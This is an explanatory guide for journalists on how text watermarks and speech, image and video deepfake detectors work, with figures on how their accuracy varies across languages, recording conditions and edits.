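Plain text has no metadata in which to store a record, so any mark has to be in the words. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and…", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey", and it hardly matters which. To watermark the text, the software makes such choices using a number it computes from a secret key and the last few words, instead of an ordinary random number.

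The simplest scheme to follow is KGW, which uses a green list. At every step the software combines the key with the preceding text and uses the result to divide the model's whole vocabulary into green and red tokens. It then slightly raises the chances of the green ones. For the next token it divides the vocabulary afresh. A reader notices nothing, but a long text ends up with more green tokens than chance would produce. The checker has the key, so it can repeat every division and count the green tokens without running the language model at all:

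z = (G − γT) / √(T × γ × (1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens in the text, G is the number of green ones, and γ (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. The score z is the number of standard deviations between G and the count expected by chance. In a text of 200 tokens with half the vocabulary green, chance would produce about 100 green tokens. If the checker counts 130, z is 4.2. A common cut-off is 4, which *Uncovering the Hidden Threat of Text Watermarking from Users with Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (Al Ghanim, Xue and colleagues, 2025) also uses. An unmarked text would exceed this cut-off about once in 30,000 times if its tokens were independent.

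The score depends heavily on the length of the text. A 40-token message with the same proportion of green tokens, 26 of them, scores only 1.9, and about one in 35 unmarked messages of that length would score at least that high by chance. Many WhatsApp messages are this short or shorter.

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. It replaces the green list with a knockout tournament. *Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the tournament in detail. The software draws several candidates for the next token from the model's own probabilities and pairs them off. It uses the key to assign each candidate a 0 or a 1. The higher value wins, and ties are broken at random. Suppose the four draws are "grey", "overcast", "grey" and "windy". In the first round "grey" gets 0 and the other two get 1,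 so "overcast" and "windy" go through. In the second round "overcast" gets 0 and "windy" gets 1, so "windy" goes into the text, having scored 1 in both rounds.

The checker recomputes these values for every word of a suspect text and averages them. The average is near 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text. The designers call such schemes non-distortionary because, averaged over all possible keys, each word appears as often as it would without the watermark.

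Each company's key detects only that company's watermark, so Anthropic can't recognise a text from another company's model. Milis and colleagues point out that most companies keep their text checkers private. To check one anonymous leaflet thoroughly, a newsroom would have to ask every company.

### Why the language of a text matters

A tournament can watermark a word only where the model has several plausible choices. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", every candidate will be "Mathematica", so the same word wins whatever the key and adds no evidence. The places where a choice is possible differ between languages. Park and colleagues note that in English a noun almost always follows "a quiet", whereas a Korean noun with an object marker may be followed by a verb, an adverbial or a modifier. Their scheme runs more rounds of the tournament where the grammar leaves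 more choice, and it reached an AUROC of 0.996 across six languages and two kinds of text. But it needs a large text collection and a part-of-speech tagger for each language, and many low-resource languages have no good tagger.

The model also has to stay in the language of the prompt. *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often three open models did so. One stayed in Turkish only 57% of the time, and another stayed in Hindi 52% of the time. A model that is weak in a language drifts out of it and makes less usable choices. For three of the six watermarks tested, including SynthID-Text, this drift was the best predictor of poor detection when the task was to continue a text.

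A third difference is that models tend to split words into more tokens in languages that take up less of their vocabulary. The watermarking software can intervene at every token, so a sentence with more tokens gets more interventions. In the study, this mostly affected how natural the text was and, except for one scheme, had little to do with whether the checker detected the watermark.

### The audit of eleven languages

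Nemecek and colleagues tested whether a watermark that works in English works equally well in other languages. They compared six schemes in English, Dutch, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Turkish, Vietnamese, Hindi, Arabic, Chinese and Japanese. The schemes were KGW; SynthID-Text; Unigram, which keeps one green list for the whole text; XSIR, which groups words of the same meaning across languages so that the mark can survive translation; and two non-distortionary designs, EXPEdit and DIP. The researchers generated the text with small open models from the Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families.

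The researchers used two versions of each generator. They gave the base model, which only continues a text, the same sentences in all eleven languages. They gave the instruction-tuned model, which has had further training to answer requests, as chatbots have, prompts written by native speakers. For every combination of language, scheme, generator and version, they produced 500 pairs of texts of up to 200 tokens, one marked and one unmarked, or about 200,000 texts in all. They then set the detection threshold to flag 1% of the unmarked texts, first with one threshold for all languages and then with a separate one for each.

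The table gives the share of marked texts that the checker caught, averaged over the eleven languages. The range runs from the worst to the best of the three generators:

| Scheme | Base, shared threshold | Base, threshold per language | Instruction-tuned, shared threshold | Instruction-tuned, threshold per language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 99.7–100% | 99.8–100% | 60–94% | 60–94% |
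| KGW | 97–99% | 97–99% | 39–69% | 41–72% |
| EXPEdit | 99–100% | 99–100% | 23–58% | 24–59% |
| DIP | 93–98% | 93–98% | 20–51% | 21–52% |
| Unigram | 0–90% | 80–97% | 4–55% | 15–64% |
| XSIR | 22–78% | 79–83% | 4–27% | 13–30% |

The results for instruction-tuned models matter most to a newsroom, because people who make propaganda with AI mostly use chatbots. SynthID-Text held up best by a wide margin, but its average detection rate depended heavily on the generator, at 94% for Qwen, 91% for Mistral and 60% for Gemma. Detection was also weaker in some languages, and with Gemma the checker caught only 42% of the marked Vietnamese texts.

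The researchers suggest that chat-style answers leave more choice of words, which brings the scores of marked and unmarked texts closer together. This seems to conflict with their own finding that a watermark needs choice. The drop may instead occur because instruction tuning usually makes a model more certain of its next word, which leaves less room for the watermark to influence the text. SynthID-Text was hardest to detect with Gemma, whose marked texts were also almost indistinguishable in quality from unmarked ones, as if the watermark had changed very little. This fits the second explanation. The two versions also received different prompts, so the study can't show how much of the drop comes from the training and how much from the prompts.

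Loosening the threshold to allow false alarms on 5% of unmarked texts raised SynthID-Text's detection rate with Gemma from 60% to 79%. If 5% of the texts a newsroom checks carry the mark, 76% of the flags would be right at the strict threshold, but only 45% at the looser one. The strict setting is clearly better for a newsroom that publishes accusations, even though it misses two in five marked texts. Both false-positive rates were measured on unmarked texts that the same models wrote, so the rate on human writing could differ.

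Watermark detection was not always worst in the same language. With SynthID-Text, it was worst in Vietnamese for Gemma, French for Mistral and Hindi for Qwen, and with EXPEdit it was worst in English for Mistral. Gaps in detection followed language families more than chance would explain, but six of the eight families had only one language in the test, so this is weak evidence about a whole family such as Turkic. The pattern was clearer for text quality, which watermarking never reduced most in English but did several times each in Arabic, Hindi, Turkish, Vietnamese and Japanese.

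All eleven languages are in the top two of Joshi and colleagues' six resource classes, so none is low-resource by that scheme. For Hausa or Khmer, the audit can suggest only whether detection would be better or worse, not by how much. Detection is probably worse in those languages if drifting out of the prompted language weakens the mark and models drift more in languages they know less well. A larger model may not help. In a trial with a Qwen model ten times the size, detection did not improve for any of the three schemes covered, though the trial included no instruction-tuned version.

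### One threshold for all languages

Two of the worst results in the table happened because the detection threshold was wrong. When Gemma's base model used Unigram, the checker caught nothing in any of the eleven languages, although marked texts scored higher than unmarked ones 99% of the time. The model had drifted into the wrong language in some unmarked texts, and some of these scored so high that they raised the shared threshold from 4.5 to 14.1, above the scores of nearly all marked texts. Setting a separate threshold for each language raised the average share of marked texts caught to 80%, and removing the wrong-language texts raised it to 99%.

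XSIR with Qwen's base model failed differently. At the shared threshold, the checker detected 82% of marked Hindi texts, 17% of English ones and 5% of Portuguese ones. With a separate threshold for each language, English rose to 69% and Portuguese to 96%, while Hindi fell to 53%. The fall means that Hindi needed a higher threshold than the shared one, which had been flagging more than 1% of unmarked Hindi texts.

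A watermark detector that uses one threshold for all languages can harm writers in one language even when its overall false-positive rate looks fine. A threshold that flags 1% of 5,500 unwatermarked texts flags 55 of them. If all 55 were among the 500 texts in one language, that language would have a false-positive rate of 11%, and the company could still truthfully advertise 1%. A newsroom with access to a text checker should ask which languages the company used to set the threshold.

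Separate thresholds usually do little to improve detection for chatbots. In 14 of the 18 combinations of scheme and generator that Nemecek and colleagues tested, they improved detection by less than five percentage points, and for SynthID-Text they changed it by less than one. These figures are evidence against the paper's claim that the drop with instruction-tuned models is mostly a calibration problem. Marked and unmarked texts overlap more with these models, so better detection would require a longer text or a stronger mark.

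### After translation

Misinformation often crosses languages before it reaches a newsroom, and translation replaces the words that carry a text watermark. A user may remove the watermark unintentionally by prompting a chatbot in English, translating the answer into Indonesian and editing it by hand. Al Ghanim and colleagues tested four watermarking schemes, including KGW and XSIR, in English, Arabic, Chinese and Indonesian, and found all of them vulnerable to translation. XSIR, which was designed to survive translation, showed some promise in their tests but was among the weakest schemes in the later audit, even on untranslated text.

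Translation can also watermark a text that a person wrote. Claude chooses every word of its translations, so Anthropic's checker may flag them. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raises the case of press officers who use Claude to translate or clean up a release they drafted themselves. This will be common where organisations work in several languages. If an aid agency's staff write a statement in English and use Claude to translate it into Swahili, the translation would carry the same mark as a fake statement generated by Claude. A mark on the Swahili text is therefore a reason to ask the agency for the English original.

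If a suspicious text reads like a translation, it's worth looking for the original, which may still have an intact watermark. If the reporter can't find it, translating the text back into the likely source language can restore some of the watermark signal, according to Al Ghanim and colleagues, though probably too little to detect in a short post.

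## Checking a voice clip with a detector

When the withdrawal note has no readable watermark and nobody can produce an earlier copy, the main evidence left is the sound, which a speech detector can score. Researchers have tested these detectors in dozens of languages, and the results range from almost no errors to worse than guessing, sometimes for the same detector. The language of the clip explains part of this range, and the way researchers built their tests explains the rest.

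### From sound to verdict

Most recent detectors work in three stages. First, a large speech model turns the recording into a long list of numbers, called features. Its developers pretrained it on ordinary speech without labels, so it learned what speech is generally like before it processed any fakes. A common choice is XLS-R, which learned from 436,000 hours of speech in many languages (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*). Second, a much smaller program, the classifier, reduces the features to one score. Developers train it on clips known to be genuine or synthetic. Third, the software compares the score with a threshold and displays a verdict.

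The clues that a clip is synthetic are usually inaudible. Many speech generators end with a vocoder, the component that produces the sound wave, and vocoders can leave small breaks in the wave's phase or distort the resonances of the voice. In training, the classifier learns whatever separates the genuine clips from the synthetic ones, whether that is these flaws or an accident of how the collection was assembled.

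A detector can depend on accidental features of a recording, such as its silences. In *Segmented vs. Contextual Phoneme Encoding for Cross-Language Audio Deepfake Detection*, Nallaguntla, Fursule and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on German, English and Spanish and tested them on five other European languages. One design cut each clip into single speech sounds and analysed each in isolation. Its equal error rate (EER) rose from 12% to 36% when the researchers removed the silences, so it had relied mostly on the pauses. The EER of a design that analysed the whole clip before dividing it up rose only from 4% to 6%. The pauses in a voice note recorded in a busy courtyard are very different from those in an audiobook, so a detector of the first kind would probably perform badly on it.

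Language is the same sort of shortcut. A pretrained speech model's features carry a lot of information about which language someone is speaking. Kim, Um and Kim (2026), in *Language Orthogonalization for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Audio Deepfake Detection*, found that both genuine and fake clips cluster by language in the feature space. If every genuine training clip was in English, the classifier has had little chance to learn to tell fake speech from speech that isn't in English. The risk is greatest when the training data includes fakes in a language but no genuine recordings in it, because the language then predicts the label.

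### Sixty-six languages without a genuine voice

Borodin and colleagues published the widest test of this problem in March 2026. They generated 2,732 hours of speech with 24 openly available synthesizers in 66 languages, 45 of them low-resource by their 100-hour rule, and ran 11 public detectors on it. They set each detector's threshold using six existing benchmarks pooled together, mostly in English with some Chinese, choosing the point where the error rates on real and synthetic speech were equal. They applied that threshold unchanged to all 66 languages, which is much the same as what a newsroom does when it downloads a detector and uses it without adjustment.

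The table shows the share of synthetic clips that five of the detectors caught:

| Detector | English | Swahili | Danish | Welsh | Average, 45 low-resource languages | Average, all 66 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aasist3 | 93% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 0.2% | 93% | 90% |
| df_arena_1b | 87% | 70% | 7% | 29% | 74% | 71% |
| tcm_add | 13% | 9% | 7% | 93% | 51% | 46% |
| rescapsguard | 13% | 50% | 55% | 92% | 41% | 41% |
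| nes2net | 6% | 3% | 0.1% | 97% | 38% | 34% |

The Danish and Welsh clips all came from one synthesizer, Piper, so the synthesizer can't explain the difference in their catch rates. The detector aasist3 caught nearly every Danish clip and almost no Welsh ones, a gap of more than 99 percentage points, while nes2net did the reverse. Each detector fails on different languages, and a newsroom can't predict which ones from a language's size or family. Swahili, the only African language in the corpus, had catch rates from 0.2% to 99.6% depending on the detector.

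In Borodin and colleagues' summary table, ten of the eleven detectors have a higher average for low-resource languages than for all languages, and the exception, rescapsguard, is only half a point lower. This conflicts with their statement that several detectors degrade noticeably in low-resource conditions. Nine of the eleven also caught a smaller share of English fakes than of fakes in general. A likely reason is that the synthesizers differ between languages. The corpus mixes older, non-neural programs with recent voice-cloning models, and small languages rarely have the latest ones. Their fakes may therefore be easier to catch, but that advantage will shrink as cloning models add languages.

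A bigger problem is that the corpus lacks genuine speech, so its results don't show whether a detector tends to flag everything. A newsroom choosing by average catch rate on this corpus would pick aasist3, which seems to have that tendency. On the pooled benchmarks, which include genuine clips, its EER was 41%, while the best of the eleven detectors had 6%. If it performed the same way on 1,000 voice notes, 50 of them synthetic, it would flag about 30 of the fakes and 390 genuine notes. Only 7% of its flags would be right, hardly better than the 5% from picking notes at random.

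The researchers deliberately left out genuine speech. They argue that if they had taken it from existing collections, a detector could have told the two sets apart by their recording conditions. A fair test needs genuine recordings that match the fakes in speaker, text and channel, and nobody has made these for most of the 66 languages. The corpus therefore shows that scores shift with language when the synthesizer stays the same, but it can't show how often any of these detectors would misclassify real Welsh or Swahili speech as fake, or whether a different threshold would correct the problem.

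### Is it the language or the recording?

Other collections do include genuine speech, and some of them make the language problem look almost solved. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *SpeechFake*, trained detectors on English and Chinese only and tested them in 46 languages. AASIST is a detector that analyses the sound wave directly. In the second version XLS-R supplies the features and AASIST serves as the classifier. The figures are equal error rates:

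| Detector | Passes through the training data | English | French | Hindi | 37 less-used languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST alone | 20 | 0.8% | 22.5% | 26.1% | 6.0% |
| AASIST alone | 50 | 0.6% | 9.7% | 20.3% | 4.9% |
| XLS-R with AASIST | 20 | 0.3% | 12.1% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| XLS-R with AASIST | 50 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 0.2% |

With multilingual pretraining and enough training, a detector that had seen labelled clips in only two languages made almost no mistakes in the other 44. The newest result on this material is better still. *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues, November 2026) reports that the company's commercial model had an EER of 0.44% for English, 0.35% for Chinese and between 0.00% and 0.10% for ten of the eleven other languages tested. The eleventh, Icelandic, had too few genuine clips to judge. Neural Defend tested its own product,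 but it used the complete public test files, and anyone can check the counts.

The source of the clips explains the apparent conflict between these numbers and the Welsh and Danish ones. In SpeechFake's multilingual part, the genuine speech all comes from Common Voice, which volunteers record, and the fakes come from six generators whose output was also used to train Huang and colleagues' detectors. Any difference between a volunteer's microphone recording and a synthesizer's clean output gives the fakes away in every language. This is the confound that Borodin and colleagues were avoiding.

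*XMAD-Bench* (Ciobanu, Hiji and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a detector's success depends on such familiarity. It used two test sets in each of seven languages. The first had new speakers but the same sources and generators as the training data. The second also changed the generators and the source of the genuine speech. A detector based on wav2vec 2.0, a relative of XLS-R, had an EER of 0.01% or less in every language on the first set. On the second, its EER was 4% in German, 5% in Spanish, 12% in Romanian, 25% in Mandarin, 26% in Arabic, 29% in English and 36% in Russian. English had a higher error rate than Arabic despite having the most training data of the seven languages.

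The researchers then isolated the effect of language by training the same detector on five of the languages and testing it on English and Mandarin. The EER stayed at 0.01% when the generators and sources were familiar, but was 12% when they were unfamiliar. Hong and colleagues found a similar pattern with a detector they trained on Mandarin. Its EER rose from 0.83% to between 3.5% and 4.6% on two English benchmarks, but to 24.8% on clips from eight speech generators that were not in its training data. That last test had only 326 clips, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the increase is clear. A year-old detector may therefore be less reliable on a new cloning tool than on an unfamiliar language.

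One study points strongly the other way. For *HQ-MPSD*, Li, Alber and colleagues (2025) made partial fakes in eight European languages by replacing a few words in genuine audiobook sentences with a clone of the same speaker's voice. They used one generator and one type of source, so only the language varied. Detectors trained on the English part had EERs of 0.3–4.3% in English and 22–55% in the other seven languages. Even with features from XLS-R, which was pretrained on many languages, the EER rose from 0.6% in English to 41–44% elsewhere, close to guessing. The detector that did worst in English, which used a simple hand-designed description of the sound, was the most robust in five of the other seven languages.

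Language probably mattered much more here than in the other tests because replacing a few words leaves only a faint trace, which ordinary differences between languages can easily mask. A whole-clip fake has traces from beginning to end. Training on a single language can't be the whole explanation, because Hong and colleagues also trained on only one.

South and South-East Asian languages fall somewhere between these extremes. Kim and colleagues tested detectors on genuine and synthetic speech in Hindi, Tamil, Thai, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Malay. Across six speech models, the average EER was 4% when they trained on five of the languages and tested on the sixth, and 15% when they trained on one and tested on the other five. The error grew with the distance between the training and test languages, as measured by language-identification software. Detectors transferred fairly well between Indonesian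 and Malay and between Hindi and Tamil, but much worse between the South Asian and South-East Asian groups.

In *Bridging the SEA Gap*, Chetia Phukan, Girish and colleagues (2026) covered the same six languages with a newer type of fake. They passed genuine recordings through neural codecs, which compress speech into a short code and rebuild it, because recent voice models produce sound this way. Detectors trained mainly on English did badly on these clips, and adding the new material to the training data improved them. However, the label "fake" can mislead here, because the words in the recordings are unchanged. ASVspoof 5, the standard English benchmark, labels a genuine clip as genuine even after it has passed through the codec EnCodec, while this collection uses the same codec to make fakes. If a detector trained on such data flags a newsroom's clip, the clip may be a voice clone or real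 speech that an app compressed.

### What forwarding, noise and editing do

The ARCAS report is useful beyond its headline figures because one unchanged model went through many kinds of damage. The first column of figures gives the share of synthetic clips it caught, and the second the share of genuine clips it wrongly flagged:

| Condition | Synthetic clips caught | Genuine clips flagged |
|---|---|---|
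| Opus compression, as in WhatsApp (English) | 99.99% or more | 0.2% |
| Opus at telephone bandwidth (English) | 99.8% | 0.3% |
| Clips from seven social platforms (14 languages) | 79% | 4% |
| Played through a loudspeaker and re-recorded | 58% | 0.6% |
| Half or more of the clip synthetic (English) | 95% | 0% |
| 10–25% of the clip synthetic (English) | 27% | 0% |
| Less than 10% of the clip synthetic (English) | 4% | 0% |

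Compression alone barely affects a strong detector, so forwarding a WhatsApp note as a file shouldn't hide a clone from it, at least in English. However, the researchers simulated only one or two rounds of compression, on otherwise clean recordings. The model made more errors on real clips from social media, where its EER was 9.1% for English and 12.3% for Chinese, compared with less than 0.5% for both languages in SpeechFake. The EER was 2.4% for Spanish, 15.2% for Hindi, 26.1% for Turkish and 28.7% for Portuguese. In Russian the model caught only 23% of the fakes, although there were just 44 of them. It still did far better than the academic detectors that other researchers had tried on the same clips. Used as downloaded, those detectors had EERs of 40% to 50%.

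Re-recording from a loudspeaker reduced detection more than any compression in the table, because the room's echo and the limits of the two devices cover up the generator's traces. The catch rate varied by phone and was 44% on a Samsung Galaxy A54. Some academic detectors make the opposite error and flag genuine speech as fake. According to Selvarajan and colleagues, detectors trained specifically on replayed audio flagged about a third of the genuine recordings that had been played and re-recorded. Both errors are reasons to score the first recipient's file.

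The most worrying results in the table are for short edits. If somebody takes a real campaign speech and replaces "stand" with "withdraw", the synthetic part may be half a second out of ten. A detector that gives one verdict for the whole clip will almost certainly label it genuine. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much, because the missed fakes scored very low. On another set of clips, each with only one word changed, half of the missed fakes scored 0.004 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. A reporter would find "0.4% likely to be AI" reassuring, but that score means very little for an edited recording. It may help to cut out the suspicious sentence and score it separately, since the synthetic part makes up more of the shorter clip.

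Background noise can also make a detector much less accurate if it wasn't trained on noisy audio. Hong and colleagues added noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels, meaning the speech was ten times as powerful as the noise, and the EER rose from 0.83% to 16.24%. Training on artificially degraded clips reduced it to 2.55% and slightly improved results on clean audio. Ciobanu and colleagues tested a detector built on the encoder of Whisper, the speech recognition model, with Romanian clips. Its EER rose from 2.2% to 5.9% under noise so heavy that some words were hard to make out. Because robustness to noise depends on training, a newsroom choosing between tools should ask whether the developer trained on noisy recordings.

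### Genuine speakers who sound fake

For an editor, a false alarm is usually worse than a miss, because it can lead the newsroom to call a real recording fake and its speaker a fraud. There is much less evidence on false alarms than on catch rates, and the evidence that exists is reason for caution.

The ARCAS model flagged 22.3% of genuine Polish audiobook clips as synthetic, but no more than 4.4% in any of the other seven languages tested. If 50 of 1,000 clips were synthetic, a tool with the Polish false-alarm rate would be right in only 19% of its flags, even if it caught every fake. Polish is a well-documented European language with tens of millions of speakers, so a newsroom would have had no reason to expect this error rate.

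*FairSSD* (2024) tested a set of detectors on genuine English speech from speakers with different accents. Nearly all had higher false-positive rates for South Asian and Australian speakers, and accuracy was best for American accents, which dominate the usual training data. One detector, which combined wav2vec 2.0 and AASIST, wrongly flagged South Asian women about 52 percentage points more often than Canadian women. For men, the largest gap was about 33 points, between South Asian and Australian speakers. The study did not test Bengali or Tamil, but a politician in Dhaka or Colombo who gives a speech in English is at risk of having a genuine recording flagged as fake.

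Newer detectors may have less of this problem. On the social media clips, ARCAS correctly identified 99.7% of the genuine Hindi recordings. Its false positives clustered by platform instead, with 546 of 774 on the Chinese video site Bilibili. It also caught 99.998% of 741,594 synthetic clips in Hindi, Tamil, Bengali and Telugu, but that collection has no genuine speech, so the false-positive rate for Tamil, Bengali and Telugu is unknown.

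There seems to be no published false-positive rate for sub-Saharan African languages. SpeechFake merges 37 of its languages into one figure, which would hide a bad result in any one of them, and the Swahili clips of Borodin and colleagues are all synthetic, so they can't give a false-positive rate. The closest evidence of a problem comes from Arabic. In XMAD-Bench, a detector called AST, which analyses an image of the sound's frequencies, labelled many genuine Arabic clips as fake when they came from YouTube instead of Common Voice. Another detector made both kinds of error on the same clips, so the bias depends on the detector as well as the language.

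Some of these errors are easy to fix because only the threshold is wrong. The Whisper-based detector had an AUROC of 0.995 on the unfamiliar Romanian clips, so it ranked fakes above genuine clips almost perfectly. The best threshold would have given an error rate of about 2%, but the detector misclassified a quarter of the clips at the threshold it used. A newsroom could recover most of the lost accuracy by testing the detector on local recordings and resetting the threshold. This would not help with Arabic, where the detector's AUROC was 0.66 and the scores of genuine and synthetic clips overlapped heavily.

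### Taking the language out of the features

Developers can also address the problem before the classifier produces a score. Language orthogonalization, a method from Kim and colleagues, needs no genuine or synthetic recordings in the language where the detector will be used, which makes it interesting for languages that have none.

They first run every training clip through a separate program that identifies languages. It describes the language of a clip with 256 numbers, and similar languages get similar numbers. Next they take only the genuine clips and work out how well those 256 numbers predict the 2,048 features that the speech model gives for the same clip. The prediction is a ridge regression, an ordinary linear fit with a penalty that keeps the coefficients small. Finally they subtract the predicted part:

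adjusted features = features − (language numbers × fitted coefficients)

The classifier trains on the remainder, which is the part that the language does not explain. The regression is fitted only on genuine clips, because otherwise it might fit traces of synthesis and the subtraction would remove the evidence. A clip in a language the detector was not trained on also gets its 256 numbers, and the same subtraction applies.

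The gains were steady but modest. The table gives the EER on the languages left out of training, from the six listed above:

| Languages left out | Average of six speech models, before | After | XLS-R, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1% | 3.7% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 7.1% | 6.2% | 3.6% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 14.7% | 12.4% | 11.6% | 7.8% |

On average, the method removed between 9% and 17% of the errors, and it helped most when the new language was far from the training languages. It sometimes increased errors when the languages were closely related. With XLS-R and a single training language, the EER on languages of the same region rose from 3.3% to 4.1%, perhaps because the subtraction also removed useful information.

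Training on languages from different regions lowered the error rate more than the subtraction did. With XLS-R and two training languages from the same region, the equal error rate (EER) was 10.8%, and the subtraction lowered it to 6.4%. With one South Asian and one South-East Asian language, it was 3.0% before any subtraction. Anyone paying for recordings in one more language should probably choose a distant one. Because these are all equal error rates, a newsroom using such a detector would still have to set its own threshold.

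### What a listener adds

If the software is unreliable in a language, a newsroom may ask a colleague who speaks it to judge the clip. In *Warning* (2023), Mai, Bray and colleagues played genuine and synthetic clips to 529 people, who spotted 73% of the fakes. The figure was the same in English and Mandarin, and hearing examples of fakes beforehand helped only slightly. *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* (2021) found that native English speakers did better on English clips than other listeners, older people did worse, and players of the researchers' online game stopped improving after about 20 rounds. That study tested only English.

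Both experiments used generators that are now old, and better ones fool experts too. *Same Speaker, Not Human* (2026) tested two forensic voice examiners on recordings in English and in Czech, the language of their casework. They caught 94% of the English clips and 84% of the Czech clips made with YourTTS, an open generator from 2022, but only 65% and 63% of those made with ElevenLabs. They also flagged some genuine speech as fake. Their detection rates were no higher in Czech than in English, though the Czech test had only 16 sentences per condition and used different speakers.

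The examiners' training gave them little advantage over the public. On partly synthetic English clips from ElevenLabs, the examiners had an F1 score of 0.35, and 82 ordinary listeners had 0.29. On clips from the older generator, the ordinary listeners did better than the examiners, scoring 0.90 to their 0.68. Short courses don't look much more promising. *Listening for Expert Identified Linguistic Features* (2024) trained students to listen for particular features of speech, but even the control group, who only read a text about audio deepfakes, improved a little. How students' uncertainty changed also depended on whether English was their first language.

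None of these studies tested native listeners in a low-resource language, and the smallest language they cover is Czech. A colleague's opinion that a clip "sounds like AI" is therefore weak evidence, perhaps comparable to a mediocre detector. Colleagues are more useful for what they know, for example that the candidate never uses that word for "election" or that the accent is from the next valley.

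Comparing the voice with known recordings of the speaker has also become less conclusive. Hong and colleagues cloned 50 Mandarin speakers, using 20 minutes of speech from each, and tested the clones on the kind of speaker-verification software that banks use. They set the software to accept the wrong person only once in 10,000 attempts, but it accepted between 43% and 83% of the clones, depending on the cloning program. A match therefore no longer rules out a clone, and one radio interview can supply 20 minutes of a candidate's speech. A mismatch is still strong evidence against a clip, as in the case of Nana Patole, because a forger wants the voice to match.

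## Checking images and video with a detector

If the candidate's withdrawal had arrived as a video, the newsroom could examine the picture as well as run the soundtrack through a speech detector. A detector's accuracy on the picture may depend on the language spoken, who is in the frame, or which phones and apps handled the file. Reports of detectors failing outside the West tend to lump these causes together. The difference matters because a newsroom can often get a better copy of a file but can do very little about a tool's training data.

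### Pixels, frames and lips

Image generators, like speech generators, leave faint statistical traces in what they produce. A typical image detector shrinks the picture to a fixed size and then, like a speech detector, scores it with a large pretrained model and a small classifier. Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, describe a detector from their company, BitMind, that reduces every picture to 384 by 384 pixels and averages the outputs of four such models. This approach suits pictures generated entirely by AI, but if someone uses AI to add a tank to a genuine street photograph, only the tank carries the traces, and shrinking the picture may erase them.

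For video, the simplest method is to score single frames, perhaps 32 at even intervals, and average the scores. A temporal detector processes a run of frames together, so it can also detect flicker or a jawline that shifts from one frame to the next. Other detectors compare lip movements with the audio. One, SpeechForensics, learned how mouth movements correspond to speech from ordinary footage of people talking, and it flags clips in which the two don't match.

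Which method works depends on the type of fake. A face swap puts another person's face on real footage and keeps the original sound. A lip-sync fake changes only the mouth, to fit a new soundtrack. A talking-head program animates a single photograph, and a text-to-video model produces the whole scene. In principle, the evidence depends on the following:

| Evidence | Language | Person filmed | Equipment and copying |
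|---|---|---|---|
| Traces in the pixels | Only through writing in the picture | Yes, if the training data had few similar faces | Strongly, because compression, blur and resizing remove them |
| Changes between frames | Hardly | Yes, for the same reason | Strongly, and also through the frame rate |
| Lips that fit the speech | Yes | To some extent | Yes, through frame rate, blur and poor light |

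### The reports of 2024

In September 2024, WIRED reported that detectors were failing voters in the Global South. *Incident 801*, an AI Incident Database entry based on that story, attributes the failures to training data that favoured the English language and Western faces.

GIJN's *Spotting Deepfakes in an Election Year* describes how two WITNESS staff members tried eight free or cheap detectors in February 2024. They took screenshots of AI avatars from videos that supported a military coup in West Africa, and the detectors classified more than half of the screenshots as not AI-made.

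The West African errors could reflect bias against African faces, but the testers got similar failures with American material. A detector identified a picture of an explosion at the Pentagon as AI-generated, then classified it as real after they cropped and rescaled it. A well-known deepfake of Barack Obama passed as genuine after they lowered its resolution and cut off the end. A screenshot is also a degraded copy, so it's unclear from the West African result whether the faces or the copying caused the errors. *TRIED* (Anlen and Wojciak, 2025) later turned WITNESS's field experience into criteria for judging detectors.

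### Laboratory scores and circulating fakes

Detectors also lose most of their accuracy on material that is largely English. Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possible fakes during 2024. Many of the items came through TrueMedia.org, a free checking service that journalists used. They came from 88 websites and included 52 languages, but 78.7% of the material was in English. The table compares each detector's AUROC on the data its developers had used with its AUROC on this collection:

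| Detector | Medium | Developers' test data | Deepfake-Eval-2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | Video | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Styleflow | Video | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| FTCN | Video | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| DistilDIRE | Images | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| NPR | Images | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| UFD | Images | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| Best commercial tool | Video | – | 0.79 |
| Best commercial tool | Images | – | 0.90 |

UFD caught 99.9% of the fake images, but it also flagged 99% of the genuine ones. The commercial tools were clearly better, though none of the 22 the team tried reached 90% accuracy, the team's lower estimate for trained analysts. The researchers left out items they could not label themselves, so these figures omit the hardest cases a newsroom receives. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found much the same with political deepfakes from social media. Paid tools did better than free ones, but all struggled,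 especially with video and after simple manipulations.

Some of the errors had identifiable causes. Two of the video detectors were 21% less accurate on clips that seemed to come from text-to-video models. Accuracy was 31% lower on videos where only some of the faces were fake, and 17% lower when something other than a face was manipulated. Most of these tools are therefore poorly suited to checking a doctored crowd scene or ballot box.

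In July 2026 Miyachi and Uys tested their own product, BitMind's newer detector, on the same collection. Its AUROC was 0.92 for images and 0.82 for video, slightly above those of the best commercial tools of December 2024. They also reported that with the threshold set to flag 1% of genuine videos as fake, the detector caught only 24% of the fake ones.

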